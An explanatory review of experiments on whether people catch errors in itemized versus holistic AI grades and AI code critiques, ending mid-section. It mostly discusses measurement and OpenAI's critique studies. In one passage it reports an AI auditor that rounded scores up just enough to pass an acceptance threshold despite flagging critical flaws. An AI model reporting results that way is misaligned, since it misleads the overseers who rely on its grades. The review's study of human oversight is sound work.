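# How well people catch errors in itemized and holistic AI grades

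## What reviewers of AI grades are asked to catch, and how catching it is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade written work. Universities have tried them on essays and exam answers, and researchers use them to score other AI systems' benchmark answers. Where a grade has consequences, a person often has to check it. Nagl (2026) gives two legal examples in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade law exams. German examination law requires the examiner to read every script personally and decide the grade. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight of them from December 2027.

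A reviewer can receive an AI grade in two forms. A holistic grade is one overall score or verdict on the work, with or without a short comment. An itemized grade gives a separate verdict on each listed criterion, such as "met" or "not met", and usually a total. Few experiments have compared the two forms directly, although it seems natural that reviewers would catch more mistakes in an itemized grade. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as code review in which programmers see an AI's comments. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what kind of mistake the reviewers were looking for and how the researchers counted a catch.

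### One answer, two grades

In an invented example, a student is asked whether an $80 coat returns to its original price if a shop raises the price by 25% and later cuts the new price by 25%. The student answers that it does not: the price rises by $20 to $100 and then falls by $25 to $75, because the second 25% applies to a larger amount. The student adds that the coat would have ended above $80 if the shop had made the cut first. That claim is false, because the price would have fallen to $60 and then risen to $75. The teacher would take off a point for it, so the right grade is 4 out of 5.

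An AI grader that returns a holistic grade gives the answer 5 out of 5, with the comment "correct and well explained". For an itemized grade on five criteria, worth one point each, the same grader returns this:

| Criterion | AI's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the price after the rise ($100) | met | met |
| Gives the final price ($75) | met | met |
| Concludes that the coat is not back at $80 | met | met |
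| Explains that the two percentages apply to different amounts | not met | met |
| Shows the size of each change | met | met |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

Chen, Chow and colleagues (2025) tried this format on engineering mathematics in *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*. They turned the marking of 15 exercises into 71 yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of marks, and had an AI answer each question with a brief reason.

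The "not met" in the fourth row is a wrong criterion verdict, since the student did give the explanation. The AI in Chen and colleagues' study made a stranger mistake of this kind when checking whether a student had correctly calculated a coefficient as −j/4. It answered no, explaining that the student's expression was equivalent to −j/4 but that this was not the correct value. A reviewer who reads that reason can catch the mistake without doing any mathematics. When the AI has overlooked a minus sign, which also happened, the reason will probably look fine, and the reviewer has to check the student's own work.

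No row of the table covers the false claim about the order of the two price changes, so a reviewer could check all five verdicts perfectly and never notice it. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, point out that a correct final answer may conceal invalid reasoning, which criteria that look only at results would miss. Even the examiners' own criteria may not be enough. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A list of criteria can also lead to a valid answer being marked down when a student uses an approach that nobody foresaw. Chen and colleagues attribute 13.2% of the AI's grading mistakes to such answers.

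An AI grader can get every verdict right and still report the wrong total, for example by marking four criteria "met" and giving a total of 3. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports a similar error by an AI auditor of research packages. The auditor flagged one type of planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases but did not lower the corresponding score as far as the rubric prescribed, and in 17 of 23 packages it rounded the overall mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. Of the four errors, this is the only one reviewers should not have to look for. Both that paper and Nagl recommend using ordinary program code to compute the result from the AI's findings.

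The holistic grade contains one mistake, an overall score of 5 where the teacher would give 4. The grade gives the reviewer only a number and a friendly comment, so the reviewer must grade the answer, at least roughly, to see that the score is wrong. Even a careful total hides much of how it was reached. In Park and Han's *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays on 16 criteria. The AI-written essays scored 18.35 points higher than the students' on a 100-point scale, and two criteria, spelling norms and suitable register, made up 44.7% of the gap.

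These errors can also cancel out. If the AI had added up its verdicts correctly, the itemized total would have been 4, the grade the teacher wants. The AI would have reached it by denying a point the student had earned and overlooking a claim for which it should have deducted one. A reviewer who looks only at the total would approve this grade, and a researcher who compares only totals would count no error. The AI would still have told the student that an explanation was missing when it was there.

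### Checking the grade and checking the work

Review can mean two different jobs. In the first, the AI grades the work and the reviewer checks whether each verdict is right. In the second, the AI writes a critique that lists alleged flaws and where each occurs, and the reviewer decides what is wrong with the work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied the second job at the AI company OpenAI. They paid contractors with some years of programming experience to write critiques of code from ChatGPT. Some contractors started from scratch. Others started with an AI's critique and produced their own from it by keeping, rewording or deleting its comments and adding new ones.

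The same act can count as a different error in each job. Suppose the AI alleges a flaw where nothing is wrong (a hallucinated flaw) and the reviewer leaves it standing. In the first job, checking the AI's grade, this is a missed error because the reviewer did not overturn a wrong verdict. In the second job, listing the faults in the answer, it is a false alarm because the reviewer has marked a sound passage as faulty. The "not met" in the coat example would be a missed error or a false alarm, depending on which job the teacher had. Deleting a justified criticism is a false alarm in the first job, because the AI's verdict was correct, and a missed flaw in the second. A real flaw that both the AI and the reviewer pass over is a miss in both jobs.

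So a false-alarm figure from a study of code review can't be used as a false-alarm figure for grade checking, because it partly measures what a grade checker would call misses.

McAleese and colleagues needed several measures for this second job. Raters judged, on scales from 1 to 7, whether a critique caught a particular known bug, whether it left out any severe problem, and whether it contained at least one nitpick (a true criticism too minor to matter) or at least one fake problem. The first two measures resemble a detection rate, but the last two do not give a false-alarm rate. That would require knowing how many sound passages a critic could have attacked but didn't, which is known for a fixed list of criteria but not for a program.

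### The measures, and what they need

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes treating the oversight of AI as a signal detection problem, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same view of monitoring. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from non-errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error. A simple count of caught errors combines the two, so a reviewer who objects to everything gets a perfect count despite having no sensitivity.

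In grade checking, the detection rate D is the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer overturns, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct verdicts they overturn. Precision is the share of overturned verdicts that were wrong. Review time is the time the reviewer spends per verdict, per answer or per batch.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which the overseers were language models rather than people, uses the same two rates and adds a stricter one, the "right-reason hit", for which the overseer must also name the criterion that the faulty decision violated. The stricter measure would also matter for holistic grades. A teacher who lowers the coat answer from 5 to 4 because it seems a bit short has reached the right score without noticing the actual error. Studies also define hits and false alarms differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" means that a person accepted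 correct advice and a "false alarm" that the person accepted incorrect advice. Over-reliance (accepting the AI's output when it is wrong) therefore counts as a false alarm in that study, but as a missed error in grade checking.

These measures depend on a reference label, an answer that the researchers treat as correct. Without one, they cannot count the errors that everybody missed, which belong in the denominator of D. They also cannot tell whether an overturned verdict fixed an error or introduced one, which they need to know to calculate F and precision. They can measure review time without a reference label, but a short time means little until they can divide it by the number of real errors fixed.

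One of the two main ways researchers get their labels is by planting errors. In a study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors edited subtle bugs into code and described each one as if they had found it in review. Raters agreed with one another more about critiques when they had such a description. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones. In that study, they were more severe and harder to spot than the bugs people had caught in ordinary use.

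The other way is to have experts agree on the correct answer. Chen and colleagues' two graders gave the same yes-or-no verdict 83% of the time and discussed the rest until they agreed. One grader's first judgments matched that consensus 93.8% of the time, the other's 86.8%, and the AI's 92.5%. When the graders rechecked the AI's apparent mistakes, they found that 7.5% were their own, so a reviewer counted as missing those errors would have been right.

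Errors are harder to define in holistic grades than in itemized ones. Nagl cites 15 scripts from a German mock law exam, each graded by 15 or 16 people who had the model solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. If an AI gives such a script 11 points and the reference grade is 9, the researcher has to set a tolerance to decide whether that is an error, and the detection rate will depend on that tolerance. A 60% detection rate for criterion verdicts is therefore not equivalent to a 60% rate for overall scores. A fair comparison of the two formats would need a common measure, such as the distance between the final grade after review and one reference grade, reported with the time spent on review.

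Reference labels are needed to measure error detection, because how often a reviewer agrees with the AI doesn't show how many of its errors the reviewer catches. If 95% of the verdicts are correct, a reviewer who approves everything unread agrees with the AI 100% of the time and detects no errors, while a perfect reviewer agrees 95% of the time. A high agreement rate alone therefore can't distinguish an excellent AI from a reviewer who isn't checking.

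Worse, seeing the AI's output can lead people to agree with it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label quotes from community conversations by theme. The majority's labels covered 40% of what GPT-4 had proposed when workers saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87% when they reviewed GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was .47 against the independent labels and .79 against the reviewed ones. This is anchoring, a judgment pulled toward something seen beforehand. The experiment shows that reviewed labels cannot serve as the reference for scoring the same AI. It does not show that the workers moved toward wrong labels, because the themes were a matter of interpretation. The workers were also not experts, who may anchor less.

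A better design records the reviewer's opinion before showing the AI's verdict. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies reviewers who were right at first and then saw wrong advice by whether they held firm or over-relied on the AI, and those who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice by whether they accepted it. If the reviewer's first opinion already matched the AI's, the result doesn't show whether they relied on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Only getting better at telling them apart raises the detection rate without raising false alarms.

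### When a review does more good than harm

The following numbers are invented. An AI grades 100 answers on 10 criteria each, which makes 1,000 verdicts, and 5% of them are wrong. That is 50 wrong verdicts and 950 correct ones. If the errors fall independently, the chance that an answer has none is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%, so about 40% of the answers contain at least one. (Real errors probably cluster, since an unusual solution can upset several verdicts at once, and then fewer answers would be affected.)

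If a reviewer checks all 1,000 verdicts, 50 of which are wrong, and catches 60% of the wrong ones but overturns 3% of the correct ones, the review fixes 30 verdicts and spoils 28.5. That leaves 48.5 wrong verdicts, down from 50. Precision is 30 out of 58.5, or 51%, so about half of the reviewer's changes introduce new mistakes.

The general condition is easy to derive. Let p be the share of wrong verdicts. Per verdict, the review repairs pD errors and creates (1 − p)F, so it reduces the number of errors only if pD > (1 − p)F, that is, if

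D / F > (1 − p) / p.

With p at 5% the right-hand side is 19, and the reviewer in the example, with a ratio of 20, barely clears it. At 10% wrong verdicts the hurdle is 9, and at 1% it is 99. At that last rate even a reviewer who catches every single error does net harm if they overturn slightly more than 1% of the correct verdicts. The better the AI grader, the more discriminating its reviewer has to be. (How often real AI graders err is a matter for the audits discussed later.)

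Greater vigilance does not necessarily help. In the standard equal-variance model of signal detection theory, sensitivity is d′ = z(D) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a score on the normal curve. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 2.1. If they become more suspicious and catch 80% of the errors with the same sensitivity, their false-alarm rate rises to about 10%, and they fix 40 verdicts and spoil 93. If they become more cautious and catch only 40%, the false-alarm rate drops below 1%, and they fix 20 and spoil 8. That net gain of 12 is about the best this reviewer can do by adjusting their caution. Further improvement requires higher sensitivity, which a good presentation of the grade might provide.

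The condition depends on two assumptions. The first is that all errors are equally bad. If an error the reviewer introduces is twice as bad as one left in place, the threshold doubles. The second is that overturning a wrong verdict corrects it. This is true for "met" and "not met" but not for scores, since a reviewer who rightly distrusts a 5 may change it to a 3 when the answer deserves a 4.

People can end up less accurate than the AI they are reviewing. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that participants in a lie-detection task reached an accuracy of only 0.76 after seeing predictions from a model with an accuracy of 0.90. They must have overturned at least about one in seven of the model's correct predictions. People are known to be poor at spotting lies, so graders with subject knowledge should do better, but they too will be less accurate than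 the AI if they overturn more correct grades than they fix wrong ones.

Itemized review also takes longer in this example. At 20 seconds per criterion, checking the 1,000 verdicts takes 5.6 hours. At one minute per holistic grade, checking the same 100 answers takes 1.7 hours. These times are invented, like the example's other numbers, but to match the holistic reviewer's total, the itemized reviewer would have to spend only 6 seconds per verdict. The AI's groundwork may not save enough time to make up the difference. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, workers took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the increase.

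There are two opposing expectations for itemized grades. The first is that they make each check easier. "Does the answer give the final price?" is a narrower question than "Is this a 4?" and has a firmer reference label, and the reason attached to the verdict can expose the mistake, as it did with −j/4. Chen and colleagues' graders called the criteria a "scaffold" that led them toward more uniform judgments. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for AI grading, similarly argues that when an AI gives separate verdicts, a good impression on one criterion is less likely to affect the others, and it becomes possible to measure which criteria are unreliable. If the same held for reviewers, D would rise and F would fall.

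The other expectation is that itemizing adds checks and draws attention to the list instead of the answer. If a reviewer wrongly overturns 3% of correct verdicts, a grade with ten correct verdicts has a 26% chance of gaining at least one mistake in review. Ten checks per answer also give a tired reviewer more to skip, for reasons discussed with later experiments. In the coat example, none of the table's five rows leads the reviewer to the student's last sentence. A reviewer who sees only the 5 out of 5 has to read the answer to check the grade, and may notice the false claim while doing so.

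## Experiments with AI critiques of model-written code and summaries

A critique breaks a judgment into separate claims, as an itemized grade does, and a person can check each claim on its own. But the AI chooses what to criticize instead of following a fixed list, and the reviewer can't tell from the critique how closely it examined the rest. Researchers at OpenAI tested how people use such critiques, first with summaries in 2022 and then with code in 2024. They were interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people rate an AI's answers and the AI learns to give answers that earn high ratings. If the raters keep overlooking a certain kind of flaw, the training can reward answers that contain it.

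### Eight suggested critiques of a summary

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid workers, called labelers, to write down every flaw they could find in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. The texts were very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, and labelers read only as much as they needed. Some summaries were written by AI and some by people who did the job honestly. Others were written by people who deliberately included a serious, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded what it was.

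Half of the labelers worked without help. The other half saw up to eight critiques by the AI, sorted by the AI's estimate of how helpful each one was. Labelers could copy a critique into their list with one click and edit it there. The AI had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary, so the existence of a critique was no evidence of a flaw.

One randomly chosen sample of the AI's output has five critiques of a summary of an article on Mike Pompeo's view of human rights. The summary had "principals" where it needed "principles". Three of the critiques made that correction, and the other two wrongly advised adding an "l" and adding an "a". A person who checked all five would find only one real error, and a trivial one. The AI scored the three correct critiques higher (0.58 to 0.73) than the two wrong ones (0.13 and 0.15), but in another sample it gave 0.51 to a critique that a labeler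 judged unhelpful and 0.16 to a helpful one.

Assisted labelers wrote about 50% more critiques. They took most of these from the AI and edited only 15.3% of those. When judging the AI's own summaries, labelers found something to criticize 54% of the time without help and 78% of the time with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor points, usually something the summary had left out, but labelers also reported a larger number of major and critical flaws.

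*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that people found 50% more flaws with AI help. That figure overstates the benefit because it includes critiques that were wrong. The deliberately misleading summaries provide a better test. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it (standard error of 5 points for each). The critiques helped, but labelers who had them still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

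The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether the labelers' critiques were valid. They accepted 73% of the critiques written without AI help and 71% of those written with it. The 71% covers critiques that labelers submitted after choosing from the AI's suggestions, so it is not a validity rate for the suggestions themselves. With assistance, the number of valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. At those acceptance rates, the number of invalid ones must have risen too, from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary, an increase of roughly 70%. All of these summaries contained a serious flaw. Saunders and colleagues did not make the same check on sound summaries, where a false criticism does the most damage.

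Assistance did not save time overall. An earlier round of the project varied the number of critiques that labelers saw:

| AI critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques written | Minutes per critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

Labelers saved time on searching for flaws and apparently used it to write more critiques. When Saunders and colleagues added quotations that linked each critique to the text, labelers finished a little under a minute sooner but found no more flaws. A cruder method, highlighting any wording that the critique and the text shared, saved almost as much time. Pointing labelers to the evidence seems to make checking faster but not necessarily more thorough.

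### Planting bugs in ChatGPT's code

Summaries are fairly easy to check, so AI critiques can't help much. McAleese and colleagues studied Python code instead, using a stronger AI. They trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to attach comments to quoted passages of code, and compared it with ordinary ChatGPT given the same instructions. Their contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, and they declined 4% of them. Writing one critique took them a median of about 50 minutes, so rushing can't explain the errors they missed.

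The known bugs came from two sources. Contractors made the first set by deliberately breaking working code. In the paper's example, the original code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, returns a list of n separate empty lists. The altered code, `[[]] * n`, looks like a tidier equivalent, but it puts the same list in all n places, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. After planting a bug, the contractor ran an AI critic on the code. If the critic found the bug in all three attempts, the contractor was supposed to write one that was harder to find. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also twice gave the contractors a newer critic to test their bugs against.

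The second set consisted of bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that a human rater had already caught and described during ordinary work.

The two sets of bugs are skewed in different directions. The inserted bugs are ones that an AI critic had tended to miss, which puts the AI at a disadvantage, but CriticGPT had also trained on bugs of this type, and one version learned to ignore kinds of error that were rare among them. The previously detected bugs exclude any that the first person overlooked, which favors human reviewers. Neither set can show what share of ordinary bugs a person or an AI would catch, so comparing two reviewers on the same set is safer than relying on either one's catch rate alone.

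Other contractors scored four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing who had written which. They saw a description of the known bug. They answered the questions about that bug, severe omissions, nitpicks and fake problems, and also rated how concise each critique was and how good it was compared with the other three. On the 1-to-7 scales for factual questions, the midpoint meant "unsure". McAleese and colleagues mostly used these ratings to compare critiques, so a critique rated 2 for comprehensiveness beat one rated 1, however strict the rater was, and a tie counted as half a win.

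Contractors working alone caught far fewer inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT. The bar chart showing this result doesn't print percentages, but several versions of the AI critic caught very roughly 70 to 80% of inserted bugs, judging by the axis of another chart. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on previously detected ones. One would expect a smaller lead on the second set if that set favors people.

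McAleese and colleagues reviewed the contractors' critiques and gave three reasons for the missed bugs, in order of importance: contractors wrote fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the library the code used, and some bugs were very hard. The first reason matters for grade checking because it partly reflects when people stop looking. Someone may stop after finding one convincing bug, in which case a low detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems that they couldn't recognize the next one.

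### Keeping and deleting the AI's comments

Contractors in the assisted condition started from a CriticGPT critique, typically with about four comments, and had to decide which to keep. In one published sample, the code opens a file only if its path begins with `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that this check is insecure, because a folder with a similar name would pass it. It then objected that the function opens files only for reading, though nobody had asked for more than that. A good reviewer would keep the first comment and drop the second. McAleese and colleagues remark that CriticGPT overstated the other issues in this code.

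Contractors mostly left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. The chart's scale ends at two actions per critique, so none of the four actions averaged more than that.

The next table ranks the results. Its second column refers to critiques that missed no clear and severe problem. The source charts again print no values, so the distances between rows are approximate at best.

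| Who wrote the critique | Comprehensive | Contains a nitpick or hallucinated flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | much less often than with help | least often |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | about as often as CriticGPT | less often than CriticGPT |
| CriticGPT alone | more often than ChatGPT | less often than ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT alone | less often than CriticGPT | most often |

So the AI's comments made contractors much more thorough. The contractors' edits made the AI's critiques cleaner but not more comprehensive, and did not measurably increase raters' overall preference for those critiques. On previously detected bugs, raters preferred the team's critique to an unassisted contractor's 60.4% of the time (69% confidence interval 58.0 to 62.8). They preferred the critique CriticGPT wrote alone to the unassisted contractor's 62.8% of the time (60.5 to 65.1).

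OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of this work, reports the same result as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time. This figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, not a success rate for catching bugs, and 50% would mean no difference.

The drop in spurious claims suggests that many of the comments contractors deleted were spurious, but McAleese and colleagues don't report how many true and false comments the contractors kept and deleted. Those counts would be the closest thing in this experiment to a grade checker's detection and false-alarm rates. Without them, a reviewer who deletes only bad comments can be hard to distinguish from one who also deletes some good ones, as long as the critique still covers the severe problems.

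The rate in the table's last column also depends on length, because one spurious comment counts against the whole critique. As an invented example, suppose that each comment has a 20% chance of being spurious, independently of the others. An AI critique with four comments then has a 59% chance of containing at least one spurious comment. If a reviewer deletes half of the spurious comments and nothing else, the chance falls to 34%. A person who writes a single comment has only a 20% chance, even though their comments are no more reliable than the AI's. Contractors without help did write fewer comments, which probably explains part of their good record on spurious claims.

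The contractors rarely added comments of their own, which was the only way to catch a flaw that the AI had missed. Either there was little left to find or they stopped looking once they had dealt with the AI's list. Experiments with professional developers examine the second possibility more directly.

### Longer critiques catch more and allege more

McAleese and colleagues found that, across the models they tried, critics more prone to hallucinating bugs were also more likely to catch real ones. This makes sense because a critic that comments on everything will also comment on the real bugs.

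They built a way to choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the model. A search program forces the critic to quote a passage of the code, after which it has to say something about that passage. The program draws four continuations and keeps the two with the best predicted rating, which comes from a second model trained on the contractors' judgments. It then forces another quotation from each, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. That gives 4 candidate critiques in the first round and 8 in each of the other three, 28 in all. The program picks the candidate with the highest value of

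predicted rating + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ is a setting that rewards length.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a predicted rating of 1.0, and another has five comments and a rating of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, they score 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter one wins. With λ at 0.3, they score 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one wins. McAleese and colleagues tried settings that gave averages of about two, three, four and five quoted passages per critique. As λ rose, the critiques became more comprehensive but also contained more spurious claims, so changing λ improved one only at the expense of the other.

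At a similar level of comprehensiveness, critiques by contractors working with CriticGPT had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated flaws than CriticGPT's own critiques at any setting of λ. In signal detection terms, changing λ is roughly like making a reviewer more or less suspicious, whereas the contractors seem to have added sensitivity, since they could tell some of the bad comments from the good ones. This is probably the study's strongest evidence that human review of an itemized critique helps, although it applies only to bugs that a person had caught before, and other contractors again judged the critiques.

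Where on the curve a critic should sit was a question that McAleese and colleagues left open. OpenAI later gave an answer for code review tools that programmers use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose to miss a few more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to be worth its cost, which they express as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

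where the first C is the cost that a correct comment saves and the other two are the costs of checking a comment and of a false alarm. Suppose a true comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false one wastes another 10. The comment is then worth showing only if its chance of being correct is above 37.5%. If checking takes 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 62.5%.

The formula applies fairly well to grade review. A doubtful "not met" may be worth raising if the teacher can check the reason at a glance, but perhaps not if checking it means reading a whole proof. However, the formula assumes that people do check. If nobody checks a false comment, the wrong criticism stays in the critique, which may do more harm to a student than to the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice for automatic checks during training, where nobody has to read each complaint,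 and accept many false alarms to miss fewer errors.

### Second opinions on flawless answers

One test by McAleese and colleagues resembles reviewing a holistic grade, except that a person had given the grade. The researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. Whenever CriticGPT alleged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that a first contractor had called flawless.

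The two percentages describe different groups of answers, so the fourfold difference between them does not measure how much critiques improve error detection. The 24% refers only to answers that the critic had flagged, and the 6% to flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic is any good, the flagged answers are worse to begin with. For example, if it flagged a quarter of the flawless-rated answers, and that quarter included every answer that a second contractor would have marked down anyway, a second contractor would mark down 24% of the flagged answers without seeing a critique. McAleese and colleagues do not give the share that the critic flagged, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference selection explains.

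The contractors who produced the 24% figure also saw the critique. It may have helped them notice a real problem they would have missed, or it may have led them to accept a false one. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated flaws, but doesn't give a rate. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to hide the critique from half of the contractors who reviewed flagged answers and have experts determine which answers were really bad.

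In the remaining 76% of cases, the critic alleged a problem, but the contractor did not agree that it had found a serious one. Many of those critiques may have made only minor complaints, so the 76% doesn't measure how often contractors successfully resisted false criticism. Still, the contractors clearly did not downgrade an answer every time the AI found fault with it.

### How far the raters agreed

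Nearly all of these results rest on contractors' ratings. McAleese and colleagues measured how well the raters agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was clearly highest on whether a critique had caught the known bug, and lower on whether the critique was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or hallucinated a problem.

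Raters agreed considerably more on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of the bug. But the code differed too, since the answers without a description were ordinary low-rated code and were selected less carefully.

The pattern fits the expectation that raters agree more on narrower questions. But raters who all have the same description of a bug will agree about that bug and can all miss another. The evidence is also better for the problems critics catch than for the ones they invent, because the false-alarm results rely on questions that raters agreed on less. Saunders and colleagues had found no gain in agreement from moving to smaller claims. Their labelers agreed about 75% of the time both on which of two summaries was better and on which of two critiques was better.

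### Does a better list lead to a better verdict?

A teacher who reviews an AI grade has to decide on a final grade. Both projects tried to measure whether critiques help people reach a correct verdict, and neither found a clear improvement from AI critiques.

Saunders and colleagues first had labelers compare answers, using the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the reference label. Critiques written by people made single labelers significantly more accurate, while those written by the AI produced a small gain that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this design because detecting an effect took so much more labeling. Another weakness was that an assisted labeler who caught a flaw all five people had missed would be counted as wrong.

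McAleese and colleagues avoided that problem with competitive programming tasks, where automatic tests decide whether a program is correct. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. Any claim that the passing program gave wrong results was presumably false, and contractors had to weigh it against a true claim about the failing program, which the critic had often failed to make. The researchers had generated many programs per task to get pairs that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique per program, from an early critic without the search procedure. A stronger critic might do better. Even so, this is the only test in either project with an objective reference label for the whole verdict, and the large gains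 in critique quality did not show up in it.

An AI's overall verdict and its list of flaws can also contain different information. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to say whether a summary had any flaws, as well as to write critiques. Its yes-or-no judgments were better at picking the better of two summaries than its critiques were, even after people had checked the critiques. The critiques apparently left out some of what the judgments were based on, though that may not always have been good evidence. The model could have learned to recognize the style of a careless writer. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques can also catch flaws that a verdict misses. They trained models to judge whether a program contained an inserted bug, and in the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. These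 results are an argument for showing reviewers both the verdict and the critique, though neither group tested that on people.

The experiments are limited partly by their material, since the programs were short, single pieces of code and the critics worked on errors that can be located in one place. A flaw in the structure of an argument or in the relation between two distant functions is harder to show with a quotation. Trębacz and colleagues consider CriticGPT a tool for simpler tasks that was unsuitable for practical use, and their later reviewer can run code and look through the whole project. The 2024 hallucination rates in particular are weak evidence about current models. Later research tries having people critique the AI's critiques, which raises the same question about the new critiques.

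Neither project gave any group of reviewers an overall AI score without a list, which is the largest gap for a comparison of formats. The control groups got nothing from the AI, so the experiments measure the benefit of a critique over no help, rather than over a holistic grade. Contractors who saw a score of 3 out of 7 would know that there was probably a bug to find, and some would go on to find it themselves, but those who saw a 7 might stop looking early.

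## Experiments with professional developers given an AI code review

If reviewers stop searching once they have dealt with an AI's list, as OpenAI's contractors may have done, they miss every error the list leaves out. To detect this, researchers need to know about errors the AI overlooked. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted issues in 12 programs and had 29 developers review them, some with an AI review to start from and some without.

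### Three ways to start a review

All but one of the developers were working professionals, and the other had been one. They averaged 11.4 years of programming experience. The six programs were small, from 75 to 528 lines long, and each had a Java and a Python version. Tufano and colleagues planted 48 issues in them, one to seven per program, and avoided obvious ones such as bugs that crash the program. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match what the code did. The rest were functional errors, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

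Developers reviewed code under three conditions. In the first, they started without an existing review. In the second, they started from the output of ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, which the researchers had simply asked for a detailed code review. For the third, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatic. This was meant to simulate a future AI that finds everything important. In both assisted conditions, developers could keep, reword or delete the comments and add their own. Each developer did up to three reviews, in different conditions and on different programs. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with the same mix of programs in each.

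| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

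Developers who started from GPT-4's review listed about 50% more issues than those who started without one, but they found no more of the planted issues. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers found very few additional ones.

Two outside developers rated how severe the issues were, from 1 (no need to fix it before approving the code) to 3 (a showstopper). Planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that unassisted reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's additional issues averaged 1.6. In one comment that both raters gave a 1, GPT-4 called a method's logic sound and suggested adding explanatory notes to code that was already fairly clear, but it had missed the hexadecimal bug. Still, the median rating for GPT-4's additional issues was 2, so they weren't mostly nitpicks. The raters agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.315, where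 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Did the list narrow the search?

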